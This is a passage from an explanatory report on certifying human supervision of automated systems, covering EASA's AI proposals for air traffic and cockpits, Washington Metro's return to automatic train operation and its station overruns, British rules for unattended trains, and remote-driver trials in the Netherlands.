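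These figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate also makes the evidence hard to collect. To be 95 per cent confident that controllers catch at least 95 per cent of bad proposals, evaluators need to see them catch about 59 in a row. The improved assistant would take four years to make that many bad proposals on its own. Evaluators can insert bad proposals to save time, but controllers who see several in an afternoon will be more alert than those who see one a month. The best compromise is probably to insert them rarely, in long and otherwise normal simulated shifts, and to accept a less certain result.

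### HUCAN: taking a sequencing assistant through the stages

An applicant who runs such trials only at the end of development may have to redesign the system at great cost. HUCAN, a project in SESAR, the EU's research programme for air traffic management, has tried to raise certification questions earlier in development. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues describe a method for assessing a design repeatedly as it matures.

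The method uses two scales. Technology readiness levels indicate how mature the technology is, and human readiness levels indicate how ready it is for the people who will use it. A neural network may run perfectly on the tower's computers before anyone has checked whether controllers can work with it. At each stage, the team selects the certification objectives that apply and the areas in which the system must perform well. The ten areas include human factors, safety, security, liability and efficiency.

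The team then works through a cycle of seven steps:

1. Agree the scope and the criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the people, the technology, their tasks and how they interact, including every assumption.
3. List what can vary, from ordinary sensor errors and human reaction times to rare failures.
4. Build scenarios in which these variations combine to cause harm.
5. Assess the scenarios.
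6. Compare the results across all areas and change the design if necessary.
7. If the results are too uncertain to judge, improve the data or the methods and assess again.

Steps 2 to 4 might have led Boeing to test a faulty MCAS sensor together with all its alarms.

HUCAN offers a toolbox of 15 assessment methods, each matched to a range of readiness levels. The table shows how they fit together, using the example of an air traffic sequencing assistant that proposes the order in which aircraft land and take off. The methods and levels are HUCAN's, but the findings and changes are invented to show what each method is good for.

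| Method | Human readiness levels | What it might find | How the design might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a job into its steps | 3 to 6 | Controllers reorder aircraft for reasons missing from the data, such as a pilot new to the airport | The controller can fix one aircraft's place, and the assistant plans around it |
| Hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what happens if information is late, missing or wrong | 3 to 6 | A new order appears after the controller has already cleared an aircraft to land | The order freezes once the controller gives a clearance |
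| Usability testing | 3 to 6 | Controllers overlook small changes in the order | The display marks each aircraft that has moved |
| Human-in-the-loop simulation | 5 to 9 | Controllers cannot rebuild the order quickly when the assistant fails at a busy time | The display keeps the last valid order, and the tower has a procedure for reducing traffic |

The usability test and the simulation start from the controller, while the hazard study starts from the flow of information. In this example, the late clearance would be easy to miss in a usability test because it depends on two events a second or two apart, and the overlooked display changes would be just as easy to miss on a diagram. Developers need both kinds of work, and HUCAN helpfully places them side by side.

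Simulation with real operators begins only at human readiness level 5, when changing the design is already fairly expensive. HUCAN pairs it with Wizard of Oz trials, in which a hidden person acts as the unfinished AI. These trials can show early on how controllers would like to work with an assistant. They are less useful for studying errors, because the hidden person will make human mistakes, and a trained network may fail in ways that no person would think of.

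The toolbox also includes agent-based simulation, in which simplified computer models represent controllers, pilots and equipment. A team can use it from human readiness level 2 and run thousands of cases overnight. But the team has to assume how fast the modelled controllers react. If nobody checks that assumption against real controllers, the team will repeat Boeing's four-second mistake in every run.

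A group of regulators (including EASA), developers and researchers reviewed HUCAN's results. They judged the approach sound and useful, but developers found the process hard to apply and wanted practical instructions and a closer fit with how industry already validates systems. Lanzi and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs to be tried on more cases. It contains no methods for learning assurance (showing that the data and training behind a model are good enough), for which they refer to other research. They argue, plausibly, that starting early will save time and money, but they do not compare projects that used the method with projects that did not.

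#### HAIKU's requirements

HAIKU, another European research project, drew up 165 human factors requirements for designers in eight areas, from human-centred design to the readiness of the organisation that will use the AI. Designers can select from them according to how mature a system is. The project's use cases include an assistant for a pilot who faces an emergency alone, the situation that made EASA so cautious in its reduced-crew study.

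A list this long is useful at the start of a project, when a team can still add features easily, but it is a poor basis for a score. An assistant might meet 164 of the requirements and lack only a clear signal that it has stopped working, and that gap could matter more than everything else on the list. For certification, the applicant would need to link each requirement to a hazard and identify the trial that showed the assistant met the requirement.

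### Objections from pilots and developers

The European Cockpit Association objects mainly to Level 2 itself. It wants human operators to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, similarly insists in its position paper *AI in Civil Aviation* that machine learning must leave pilots room to decide and keep them in control.

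EASA has partly met this concern by limiting how critical the first systems may be, barring them from learning in service, and requiring human oversight. In its paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA also accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

A complete ban on automatic decisions would be hard to reconcile with existing practice. Autopilots already move the controls without a pilot approving each movement, and Garmin Autoland selects an airport by itself. Pilots accept this partly because engineers can predict what the equipment will do. The better argument against Level 2 is that a trained model is less predictable, so it is harder for a supervisor to know when to step in.

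Requiring the operator to approve every action may not help much either. A controller who confirms 400 correct taxi instructions a day may confirm the next one without reading it. An applicant could run the same faulty instructions under both arrangements to test whether operators catch more errors when approving each action or when supervising the system.

#### Vague measures

Lanzi and colleagues compared EASA's concept paper with SESAR's handbook for research projects. They found that SESAR had a mature set of human factors methods, while EASA lacked standard assessment methods and AI-specific performance indicators. An applicant could know that its system must support shared awareness without knowing how many controllers to test or what result would be good enough.

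EASA replied in 2024 that research, certification projects and new industry standards would gradually supply the means of compliance. EASA can reasonably avoid setting one pass mark for every system, since a weather display and a runway assistant carry very different risks, but it could still standardise what applicants report. Every application could state how many operators took part, who they were, how many faulty outputs they faced, how many they missed and how long they took. Authorities could then compare systems, and reasonable pass marks might emerge from experience.

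Companies that will have to comply with the proposal also helped to write it. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the training company CAE among the members of the rulemaking group, along with the FAA. Aviation authorities often work this way because companies have much of the technical knowledge. Their involvement makes the missing measures more of a concern, since each company would propose its own where the proposal has none.

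#### Cost

120magl lists initial compliance costs and immature assurance methods among the proposal's difficulties. The costs are likely to burden small developers most, because a simulator trial with professional controllers costs about the same however many systems the company sells.

EASA replies that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the AI. It gives the example of software tools used inside approved organisations. A tool needs its own qualification if people rely on its output without a full, independent check, but may not need it if someone does that check.

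Exempting a tool saves money where a person really does check its output. Xcert AI, one of the ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026, helps engineers work through certification requirements. An engineer who reviews its output line by line provides an independent check. After a year of finding few mistakes, the same engineer may only skim it, and the reason for exempting the tool would then no longer apply, even though the software had not changed. EASA could address this by asking the organisation to insert known errors from time to time and record how many its engineers find.

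### Licences and training

The notice does not create an AI licence for pilots or controllers. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list the regulations on aircrew and air traffic controller licensing among those it may affect, but any changes to them would come through the later work on individual parts of aviation.

Waller's slides include a duty on organisations to adapt their training to AI and to assess gaps in competence and the loss of skills as risks. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that schools using AI should teach staff the three main levels, and pointed to the AI Act's article on AI literacy. He also said EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and advised schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

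General knowledge about AI is a reasonable start, but controllers also need to learn what their particular assistant gets wrong. As with drone crews, their training course should be based on the safety assessment. If controllers are expected to notice that the assistant has lost part of its radar data, they should practise with that fault, including cases where the assistant's proposals still look sensible. The course should also cover how to take tasks back, how to correct the assistant's data, and when to ignore the assistant.

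Loss of skill is harder to address because it develops after training has ended. Many safety arguments will depend on the controller being able to plan the sequence by hand if the assistant fails. New controllers may be able to do this when they qualify, but much less well after two years with a reliable assistant. An applicant whose fallback is manual planning should therefore test controllers who have used the assistant for a long time, without telling them which session will include the failure. The results would show how often controllers need to practise without the assistant, and the employer could build those sessions into the roster.

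## Metro trains with a supervising driver and with none

Metro drivers have supervised automatic trains for decades, whereas pilots and air traffic controllers have little experience of working with AI assistants. London's Victoria line opened with automatic driving in 1968, as Bickell recounts in *Automation in railway control*. On a GoA2 line like this, the safety case relies on a driver in the cab to watch the track and take over when necessary. At GoA4 nobody on the train can do this, so the applicant has to show what replaces each of the driver's tasks.

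Washington's Metro is a well-documented example of GoA2 (automatic driving with a supervising driver), because it stopped automatic driving and later resumed it under a safety commission that publishes its minutes. For GoA4 (no driver), Britain's rail regulator has examined the driver's tasks one by one.

### Fifteen years of manual driving in Washington

On 22 June 2009 a Red Line train in automatic mode ran into a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The NTSB found that a faulty track circuit, the equipment that senses whether a train is on a stretch of track, had failed to detect the stopped train, so the system treated the track as clear. The driver applied the emergency brake, but too late to prevent the collision.

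Metro has two automatic systems. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and limits their speed, whether driving is manual or automatic. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train within those limits. The faulty circuit was part of the protection system, and WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes* (2024) notes that an investigation found that ATO did not cause the crash. Metro switched ATO off anyway, and drivers ran the trains manually for 15 years.

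The best argument for this precaution is that a person who is driving may notice a stopped train sooner than a person who is only watching. But the precaution did not repair the circuits, and manual driving has its own risks. It demands steady concentration, and an article carried by BLET, a rail union, reported that the drivers' contract allowed 5 hours and 45 minutes at the controls before a 20-minute break. Drivers also sometimes pass red signals. Three trains did so on manually driven lines in less than four months from mid-December 2024, according to the *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025) from WMATA, the authority that runs Metro.

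### The return to automatic driving

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent body, reviewed the return to automatic train operation for nearly five years. It approved automatic driving and higher speeds on the Red Line on 9 December 2024 (WMSC, *Minutes*, 2025), and service began six days later.

The driver stayed in the cab and was responsible for the doors, the passengers' safety and watching the track, according to METRO Magazine. Drivers still take over in slippery conditions, when trains in both directions share one track, and when the system shows an error message. They also take over near people working on the track. A flagger stands at the eight-car marker, the point on the platform where the front of the train should stop, and tells the driver that there are workers ahead and to drive by hand until the train has passed them. The procedure specifies where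 the handover happens, what the driver is told and when the train can return to automatic mode, although WMSC does not describe it as interaction-centred design.

#### Retraining the drivers

Metro ran a pilot class in April 2023 for the instructors who would teach automatic driving, and WMSC inspectors attended unannounced (WMSC, 2023). Drivers then had to complete a course in automatic operation. Those who did received a sticker for their badge, so inspectors on the platform could check whether a driver had been trained. WMSC inspectors did this after the Green and Yellow lines switched over (WMSC, 2025). By April 2025 all 206 Red Line drivers and 158 of the 162 on the Green Line had qualified.

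The value of such counts depends on how well the drivers were qualified. In February 2024, WMSC (2024) found that Metro was not following its own procedures for certifying drivers. It ordered Metro to identify the improperly certified drivers within 30 days and certify them properly within 90. Two corrective plans have since effectively dealt with the problem, according to WMSC (2026).

### Trains that did not stop where they should

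Trains began to overrun stations as soon as ATO returned. In an overrun, the train stops beyond the eight-car marker, so that part of it is outside the platform. WMATA published these figures:

| Period | Automatic mode, Red Line | Of these, at Judiciary Square station | Manual mode, all lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December to 15 January | 84 | 9 | 24 |
| 16 January to 15 February | 69 | 20 | 24 |
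| 16 February to 15 March | 46 | 16 | 25 |
| 16 March to 5 April | 13 | 2 | 17 |

WMATA preferred to report that trains had stopped correctly in 99.97 per cent of 674,249 automatic stops, which means about one overrun in every 3,200 stops. Metro makes about 1.15 million stops a month, so drivers made roughly 3.6 million manual stops in the same period, with one overrun in about 40,000. By WMATA's own figures, trains overran about 12 times as often under automatic control as under manual control. In the last three weeks, the ratio fell to about four.

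WMSC counted 217 overruns in automatic mode and 21 in manual mode up to 8 April 2025. WMSC's manual figure is much lower than WMATA's total of 90, probably because it covers only the Red Line. By either count, automatic driving had made this hazard worse, and WMSC refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to other lines.

#### Whether an overrun is a safety problem

WMATA argued that overruns are mostly a matter of service quality. The federal transit regulator does not require agencies to report them, and WMATA knew of no comparable agency that tracked them as safety events. WMATA also argued that the rules protecting track workers do not depend on how the train is driven.

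WMSC's main concern was that an overrunning train could hit someone working beyond the platform. Passengers might also be unable to use all the doors in an emergency. WMSC had the stronger case, because the flagger who warns the driver stands at the eight-car marker, and a train that overruns the marker also passes the flagger, perhaps before the driver has received the warning. According to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*, about 38 per cent of the overruns were by three cars or more. Three Metro cars are nearly 70 metres long.

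WMATA's comparison with other agencies is also weaker than it seems. One of the two agencies it cites runs eight-car trains into ten-car platforms, and the other runs six-car trains into eight-car platforms. Most of Washington's trains are as long as its platforms, which leaves no margin for error in where they stop.

#### When the driver's help makes things worse

Some of the overruns came from the drivers' attempts to intervene. WMATA identified two buttons as possible causes, one that stops the train in automatic mode and one that cancels a station stop. On 31 December it told drivers never to press the cancel button, and to press the stop button only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was still going faster than 20 miles per hour at the 150-foot marker.

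The driver has very little time to follow that instruction. If the marker is 150 feet (46 metres) before the stopping point, a train travelling at 20 miles per hour without braking reaches that point in about five seconds. To stop there, it must brake at about 0.9 metres per second squared, which is ordinary metro braking. If the driver needs two seconds to read the speed and press the button, only 28 metres are left and the train must brake at 1.4 metres per second squared, which is closer to an emergency stop.

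WMSC inspected a class of eight students and two instructors on 5 February 2025. In its *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025), it found that the slides included the new instructions and that those present had received, understood and signed them, and it recorded no defects. The inspection showed that Metro was teaching the rule, but an inspector would have had to watch drivers approach stations to learn whether they could follow it. On 22 March Metro began disabling the cancel button, which removed the chance of pressing it by mistake.

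The cluster at Judiciary Square had a different cause. The newer 7000-series trains were detecting a track marker that was not there, a fault that driver training could not have fixed.

### What the commission required before the other lines

After the refusal, WMSC and Metro agreed on a more demanding set of evidence, which they discussed at a workshop in April 2025. Metro had to set up a committee to review every overrun, show that it had disabled the cancel button or say when it would, and give a schedule for correcting the antennas on the 7000-series trains. It also had to check that drivers, controllers and track workers were following the rules. Before the last lines could switch over, it had to produce a technical analysis of the overruns.

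WMSC told Metro that its goal of stopping accurately 99 per cent of the time was a performance baseline, not a safety threshold. At 1.15 million stops a month, a system that just met the goal could stop inaccurately 11,500 times.

WMSC reported that it approved the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May and the Blue, Orange and Silver lines on 12 June. The Green and Yellow lines had somewhat better early results than the Red Line, with 25 overruns reported by the June meeting, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten days.

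#### A year of running the whole system

Station overruns continued, averaging 7.5 a day by June 2026, according to WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026). That is only about one stop in 5,000, but more than 2,700 overruns a year. In early 2025, when only the Red Line ran automatically, Metro had projected about 360. Overruns were the most frequent event reported to the commission in April 2026, according to WMSC's *Minutes* (2026), and much of the remaining problem involved the 7000-series trains. Metro was extending a software update from 32 cars to 64. WMSC recorded that in June the commissioners said the update was helping but did not appear to fix all overruns.

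The strongest argument for Metro's position is that no train in automatic mode passed a red signal in the first year of system-wide automatic operation. In early 2025, trains on the manually driven lines passed three red signals in about 3.6 million stops, a rate that would have produced about twelve in a year's service. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but drivers take over in some of the most difficult conditions, and those miles do not count towards the automatic record. Drivers still passed red signals in two rail yards in September 2025.

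Passing a red signal can put two trains on the same stretch of track, while most overruns inconvenience passengers and harm nobody. Automatic driving has probably made Metro safer on balance, as long as track workers have protection that still works when a train overruns. (A collision at Metro Center station in April 2026 has no obvious bearing on this. A maintenance vehicle was pushing a flat car that hit a stopped passenger train, and the NTSB is investigating.)

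#### Keeping up the skill of driving by hand

Washington's drivers still get some manual practice because they take over in bad weather and around track work, but how much they get depends on the season and on where the work is. A driver could go several months with little manual driving and then have to drive by hand on wet rails, when stopping accurately is hardest. WMSC's conditions for extending ATO did not include a minimum amount of manual driving.

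Metro already collects the data that would show whether drivers are losing skill. It could compare each year's rate of manual overruns with the early 2025 rate of one in 40,000, allowing for the difficult conditions in which drivers now do most of their manual driving. If the rate rose, Metro could schedule regular manual runs in good weather as well.

### Measurements of signallers at work

Overruns show how the automation and the driver performed together, but not how supervising the automation affects a person. Some direct measurements of that effect come from British signallers, many of whom work with automatic route setting. This system uses the timetable to choose a path for each train and decides which train goes first when two conflict.

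Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. Each signaller used a training simulator for 30 minutes at each of three levels of automation. At the highest level, automatic route setting controlled the area. At the middle level, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller changed them, and at the lowest the signaller set every route. After 15 minutes the researchers announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and an observer recorded what they did.

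| Measure (average) | Automatic route setting | Fixed paths | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Performance against the timetable | 85% | 82% | 75% |
| Sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 6 min 5 s | 3 min 56 s | 22 s |
| Using the controls, per 15 minutes | 1 min 48 s | 3 min 5 s | 6 min 29 s |

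Automatic route setting gave the lowest workload throughout and the most consistent performance, though two of the six signallers did better with fixed paths. But workload also rose most steeply with automatic route setting when the platform closed. It doubled as the signallers went from watching trains to directing them around the blockage, compared with a rise of only a quarter in the manual condition. Balfe and colleagues describe this as a feature of "clumsy" automation, meaning automation that helps most when people need it least.

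The signallers' use of reminders may be the most interesting result for a safety case. A reminder is a marker that stops both people and the automation from setting a route over a piece of track. Reminders are meant to protect people and equipment, but the signallers also used them to stop automatic route setting from doing things they did not want. They spent about five times as long placing reminders with automatic route setting as with fixed paths. They had no better way to convey their intentions to the system, so they used a safety device to control it. Interaction-centred design requires the designer to specify what the signaller needs to send to the automation, which would have shown the need for a proper control.

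The experiment did not test whether signallers would notice a problem, because the researchers told them about the closed platform. Noticing problems is the part of supervision that matters most for operator credit. The performance score measured delays, not safety, and combined both halves of each run, so it cannot show how well the signallers coped with the disruption. Bickell, reporting a Lloyd's Register Rail review, writes that people can passively monitor a system for only about half an hour, the full length of each run. Balfe and colleagues acknowledge that six people are a small sample and that real shifts last several hours.

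Two field studies observed signallers at work. Balfe, Wilson and colleagues, in *Structured observations of automation use*, recorded signallers' activities every five seconds and found that how they monitored seemed to depend on the quality of the automation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Understanding is key*, observed experienced staff in four signalling centres for 90 minutes and linked their trust in the automation to how well they understood it.

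A lack of understanding contributed to an accident in 2013, when a train killed a cyclist at a level crossing near Witham in Essex. The warning lights were correctly red, but they often stayed red for so long that some people had begun to cross on their own judgement. Bickell explains that drivers had complained that their signals cleared late, so signallers had been using a setting meant for trains that would not stop at the nearby station. The signallers did not know that this lengthened the wait at the crossing, and the designer of the route-setting system had also misunderstood how the crossing's controls worked. A trial that measured only the signallers' workload would not have revealed either problem.

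### The British factors for a train with no staff

Washington recently advanced a plan that could let computers fully control the Red Line, and Los Angeles is seeking to build a fully automated line, according to McMurray (2026), in *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*. Without a driver, each of Metro's overruns would leave a train partly outside the platform, with nobody aboard to explain the delay or decide what to do.

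The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) supplements the British regulator's general principles with factors that an applicant would have to consider for unattended passenger trains. The whole system must achieve an outcome at least as good as one with drivers and signallers. The applicant must carry out a full risk assessment under British safety law, and the regulator names EN 50126 among the key standards for doing so.

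| Driver's task | What replaces the driver | What the operator must have or record |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the track | Sensors that detect obstacles and brake the train, looking further ahead at higher speeds, where this is reasonably practicable | Before the train restarts, an authorised person records the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue |
| Closing the doors and departing | Proof that all doors and platform barriers are closed and clear, and that nothing is in the gap or on the track ahead | The same record, after a set number of failed attempts to close the doors |
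| Helping passengers | A voice link between every carriage and the control room, with camera pictures when someone raises an alarm | Equipment that monitors the link and reports a fault in any carriage |
| Evacuating the train | A plan prepared in advance for any part of the line | Timings in the plan, and an evacuation as prompt and controlled as with staff aboard |
| Dealing with fire | An alarm and camera pictures in the control room; no train enters an area with a known fire without permission | The suspected cause, why the fire does not endanger the train, and that it is safe to continue |
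| Moving a stalled train | A slow "limp home" mode, or staff who reach the train after others have made the track safe | Communications that last as long as the worst foreseeable incident |
| Driving on slippery rails | Detection of low grip and a warning to controllers | Plans and procedures for running in these conditions |
| Noticing damage to the line | A run without passengers after engineering work, or some other proving train after more than 24 hours without automatic service | Confirmation that the line is fit for use |

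The regulator also asks applicants to manage the transition when a train moves between areas with different grades of automation. The grades do not cover this transition. As in the aviation rules, several of these factors are interaction requirements, though the regulator does not call them that.

The factors cover tests in much less detail. To show that sensors are at least as good as a driver, an applicant needs to know how good drivers are. At 60 kilometres per hour, a train that brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared needs about 116 metres to stop, and a driver who takes two seconds to react adds another 33. Drivers therefore cannot save everyone who falls in front of a train, and a fast sensor might save more. But a driver can see a child leaning over the platform edge and slow down before there is any obstacle to detect. A fair comparison would have to include both kinds of case.

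### Who takes over the driver's responsibilities

Without a driver, the applicant needs evidence about people in three other places: the control room, the workshop and the passenger carriages.

#### Control-room staff

The regulator changed one factor in a way that gives controllers more to do. The draft, the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2022), required the system to stop the train at the next station if a passenger raised an alarm between stations. In the final text, the system alerts the controllers, who direct the train to stop at the next suitable place. This is sensible if the next station is unsafe, for example because of a fire. But the safety case now relies on a controller who may have only a minute or two before the train reaches that station, so the applicant should measure how long controllers take to respond when they are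 busy with something else.

A control room can be slow to respond to an emergency, as Washington's has been. When smoke filled a tunnel near L'Enfant Plaza station in January 2015, the control centre did not call the fire service until more than 17 minutes after the first smoke detector went off. One person died and 91 were injured. Ten years later, WMSC's auditors sampled 27 fire and smoke events and found delays of 10 to 19 minutes in six and 4 to 9 minutes in another twelve. Metro has since improved, meeting its five-minute limit in 94 per cent of 34 sampled events. These trains had drivers, who could at least talk to the passengers and start an evacuation while they waited.

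A power failure would severely test an unattended line because it stops many trains at once. If 20 trains with 500 passengers each lose power, and one passenger in 100 calls the control room, there will be 100 calls. With two controllers spending a minute on each call, the last caller waits nearly 50 minutes. Recorded announcements would answer many of the questions, but the controllers would still have to find an urgent call, such as one about a heart attack, among the rest. The British factors set no minimum number of controllers, so the applicant has to justify a number with a trial of a scenario like this. WMSC (2026) noted that in Washington, two controllers staffed every desk in the control centre until December 2025, when Metro began to consolidate the work three months earlier than planned.

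The design of the control room matters as much as the number of people in it. At Metro's Alexandria yard, staff used to protect workers on the track by fixing a clip to the control board, which prevented anyone from changing a signal or switch until someone removed the clip. The new digital board had no equivalent. Staff wrote the workers' locations in a binder, and nothing on the screen stopped them from sending a train there. They reported the problem in March 2021, but Metro made little progress on it until the commission found the problem that October. All seven yards and terminals with digital boards now have the protection.

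#### Maintainers

Drivers also catch other people's mistakes. In November 2024 a Metro mechanic left a train's automatic protection switched off, with the switch sealed in that position. The driver noticed after leaving the terminus, and Metro took the train out of service. No one was injured. Before an unattended train enters service, the British factors require it to confirm that it is safe to move and has no outstanding maintenance restrictions. That check would stop such a train only if the train could sense the switch's position or the mechanic had recorded the work correctly. An applicant should therefore leave switches in the wrong position during testing and check whether the train stays in the depot.

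Maintainers also need more protection from unattended trains, because no driver is aboard to see them and sound a horn, or to talk to a flagger like Washington's. The regulator expects these trains to stop running when people have to work near them, except in special cases such as testing a safety system.

#### Passengers

Passengers have to raise alarms, follow instructions from someone they cannot see, and stay aboard until it is safe to leave. If they force a door open, the train must make an emergency stop, alert the controllers and trigger a power cut-off. Cutting the power protects them from electric shock but may also strand other trains nearby. The regulator asks operators to tell passengers about emergency procedures and to consider those who cannot see or hear well. Trials with ordinary people, including some who have never used the line, are needed to find out whether passengers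 will follow the procedures.

With platform doors, the operator relies less on passengers to stay off the track. WMATA staff told a riders' meeting in February 2026 that such doors would stop people from climbing down to fetch a dropped phone (WMATA, 2026). The doors would also require trains to stop precisely, so Metro would first have to stop its trains from overrunning platforms.

### A driverless train that left in the wrong direction

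On 1 June 2019 an unattended train on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction from its terminus, Shin-Sugita. It ran about 25 metres and hit the buffers at the end of the track, injuring at least 14 people.

The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a broken wire that should have carried the direction command to the motors. Without a new command, the motors kept the direction of the previous trip. The train's control equipment had nevertheless confirmed to the station's equipment that the direction had changed. As with the valve light at Three Mile Island, the confirmation was based on the command, not on what the machine had done.

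A driver might have prevented the crash. If the train accelerated at one metre per second squared, it took about seven seconds to reach the buffers. A driver who felt it move the wrong way and began braking at the same rate after four seconds would have stopped it after 16 metres, short of the buffers. Neither the passengers nor a controller, who would first have had to notice the movement on a screen, had a realistic chance of stopping it in time.

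The British factors require positive confirmation from the on-board control system that it is safe to move, but the Yokohama train's equipment also gave a confirmation. An authority would therefore need to ask what each confirmation measures, and to see tests in which engineers cut the wires one at a time. The company put drivers on its trains for nearly three months while it corrected the fault. It could do so only because it still had people who knew how to drive them.

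## Main-line trains with a remote driver in reserve

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Automatic Train Operation* points out that automatic metros such as Nuremberg's run on networks that outsiders cannot enter. The operator can therefore keep nearly everything except its own trains off the track. A main line, by contrast, crosses roads, runs past fields and back gardens, and carries express, local and freight trains that brake at very different rates.

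The line between Hengelo and Enschede, in the east of the Netherlands, is a typical example. According to Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026), in *Results of automatically stabling a train*, it has 8 kilometres of double track, a speed limit of 125 kilometres per hour, and three automatic level crossings without railway signals to protect them. A train can therefore have a green signal while a lorry is stuck on the rails ahead. A train that takes one second to react and then slows at 1.1 metres per second squared needs about 580 metres to stop from the speed limit.

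Distance also makes faults harder to handle. When a trackside detector detects a hot axle bearing, the driver can stop the train, walk back and look at the wheel. A GoA4 train has no staff aboard to do this. Naumann and Dreßler, in *Tasks, roles, and workplaces in highly automated rail*, note that if a fault cannot be fixed remotely, technicians have to travel to the train, which could take a long time. They expect main-line GoA4 to start with short movements, such as shunting or bringing an empty train from its siding to the first station.

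Their proposed fallback is a remote driver, who can drive the train from a control centre when its automation cannot continue. Railways could also use remote driving by itself, without automation, and Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) covers both uses. (Europe's Rail is the EU's partnership for railway research.)

### From automation to remote driver, step by step

Engineers from NS, the main Dutch passenger operator, and CAF, a Spanish train manufacturer, built and tested such a fallback for the Hengelo–Enschede line. In the design that Braakman and colleagues describe, control passes as follows:

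1. While the train is driving itself, an onboard computer keeps checking that the obstacle-detection and location systems are connected, that the train has a valid position, and that nobody has taken manual control.
2. If a check fails, the train brakes to a stop and cannot continue automatically until the fault clears. A remote driver who notices a problem first can also apply the brakes.
3. Once the train is stationary, the remote driver switches the desk from supervising to driving.
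4. The train is now at GoA1, and the remote driver takes it onward under the protection of the signalling system.

The safety case for this sequence needs very little credit for quick operator reactions, because the train stops by itself and the remote driver takes over at a standstill. It relies instead on the driver's decision to restart the train. Between steps 2 and 3, the driver has to find out why the train stopped, where it is, what the next signal shows and whether anyone is on the track. An applicant would need to specify where each piece of information comes from and measure how often drivers restart a train when they should not.

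Stopping is also less safe on a main line than in a metro station. A train that brakes from full speed may stop across a level crossing or on a bridge, with an express due behind it. The signalling should hold the express back, but a train on a level crossing will block road traffic until somebody moves it. The longest acceptable wait for a remote driver therefore depends on where the train stops.

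The checks in step 1 do not include a working link to the remote driver. If only the link fails, the train can apparently carry on, which is reasonable as long as nothing else goes wrong. But if the location system then fails too, the train will stop with nobody able to drive it. An applicant would have to choose between stopping an otherwise working train whenever its link fails and accepting that some trains will be stranded.

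### The passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede

NS and CAF fitted the equipment to a Sprinter, a type of local passenger train. Between June and September 2025, the train made 49 runs at GoA4 among ordinary traffic, without passengers. It covered about 392 kilometres in 9 hours and 45 minutes of automatic driving. A safety driver who could take over or stop the test was always aboard, along with a supervisor, a test leader and CAF's technicians. The remote driver's desk was in Utrecht, 116 kilometres away, but remote drivers took part only in dedicated tests of the fallback.

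The train could follow a timetable, stop in the right place, couple to another train, uncouple and shut itself down. Braakman and colleagues also report that remote drivers could stop it, switch to remote driving and continue, including after the train had braked because of a fault. They don't say how many times drivers did this or how long it took, so their account shows that the handover is technically possible but not how reliably drivers can perform it.

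#### When the safety driver stepped in

In the first week of moving tests at GoA4, the safety driver took over when the timetable data did not match other trains' movements, when the train lost its position, and when it would not restart after the intermediate station. The driver also made early interventions as the train approached obstacles. By the start of the second and final week, the engineers had a reasonably stable version, and Braakman and colleagues say that the collision-avoidance system then needed no more interventions. They say observers recorded the number of interventions, but they do not publish a total.

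Some jobs stayed manual throughout. Staff entered the running number after the train activated a cab, and did the brake test after uncoupling. If a run ended short of its planned destination, the system could not close the run properly or switch to the other cab. On an unattended train, each of these would require the remote driver or a technician.

The team deliberately tested only what it calls the "happy flow", with no staged infrastructure faults, train failures or emergencies. All the tests took place in daylight, mostly in dry summer weather. This is a sensible way to begin, but a remote driver is kept in reserve for the situations that the tests left out. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the 9 hours and 45 minutes, the true rate of serious failures could be as high as one every three and a quarter hours, at 95 per cent confidence.

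#### How far ahead the train could detect a person

The moving train used a pair of cameras and a neural network to look for obstacles. It stopped at least 15 metres short of anything between the rails or within half a metre of them, and slowed down for anything farther out, up to 1.5 metres from the rails. The cameras could consistently detect a person at 50 metres, and another train or a buffer stop at 70 metres. A second set of sensors, with a zoom camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), extended these ranges to 70 and 90 metres, but the team used it only in stationary tests.

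Braakman and colleagues calculate how far the train travels before stopping, allowing one second for the equipment to react. The last row below extends their calculation to the line's speed limit.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | If the cameras detect a person 50 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m | Stops with 30 m to spare |
| 34 km/h | 50 m | Stops just short of the person |
| 80 km/h | 247 m | Hits the person at about 75 km/h |
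| 125 km/h | about 580 m | Hits the person at about 123 km/h |

They conclude that collision avoidance could cover speeds up to 34 kilometres per hour with no safety margin, or about 28 if the train has to keep the 15-metre margin. They suggest considering a limit of 30 kilometres per hour outside yards and stations, and placing detectors beside the track at crossings and curves. They give the trial's top speed as 125 kilometres per hour in some places and 80 in another, but at either speed the cameras could have done almost nothing to protect a person on the track.

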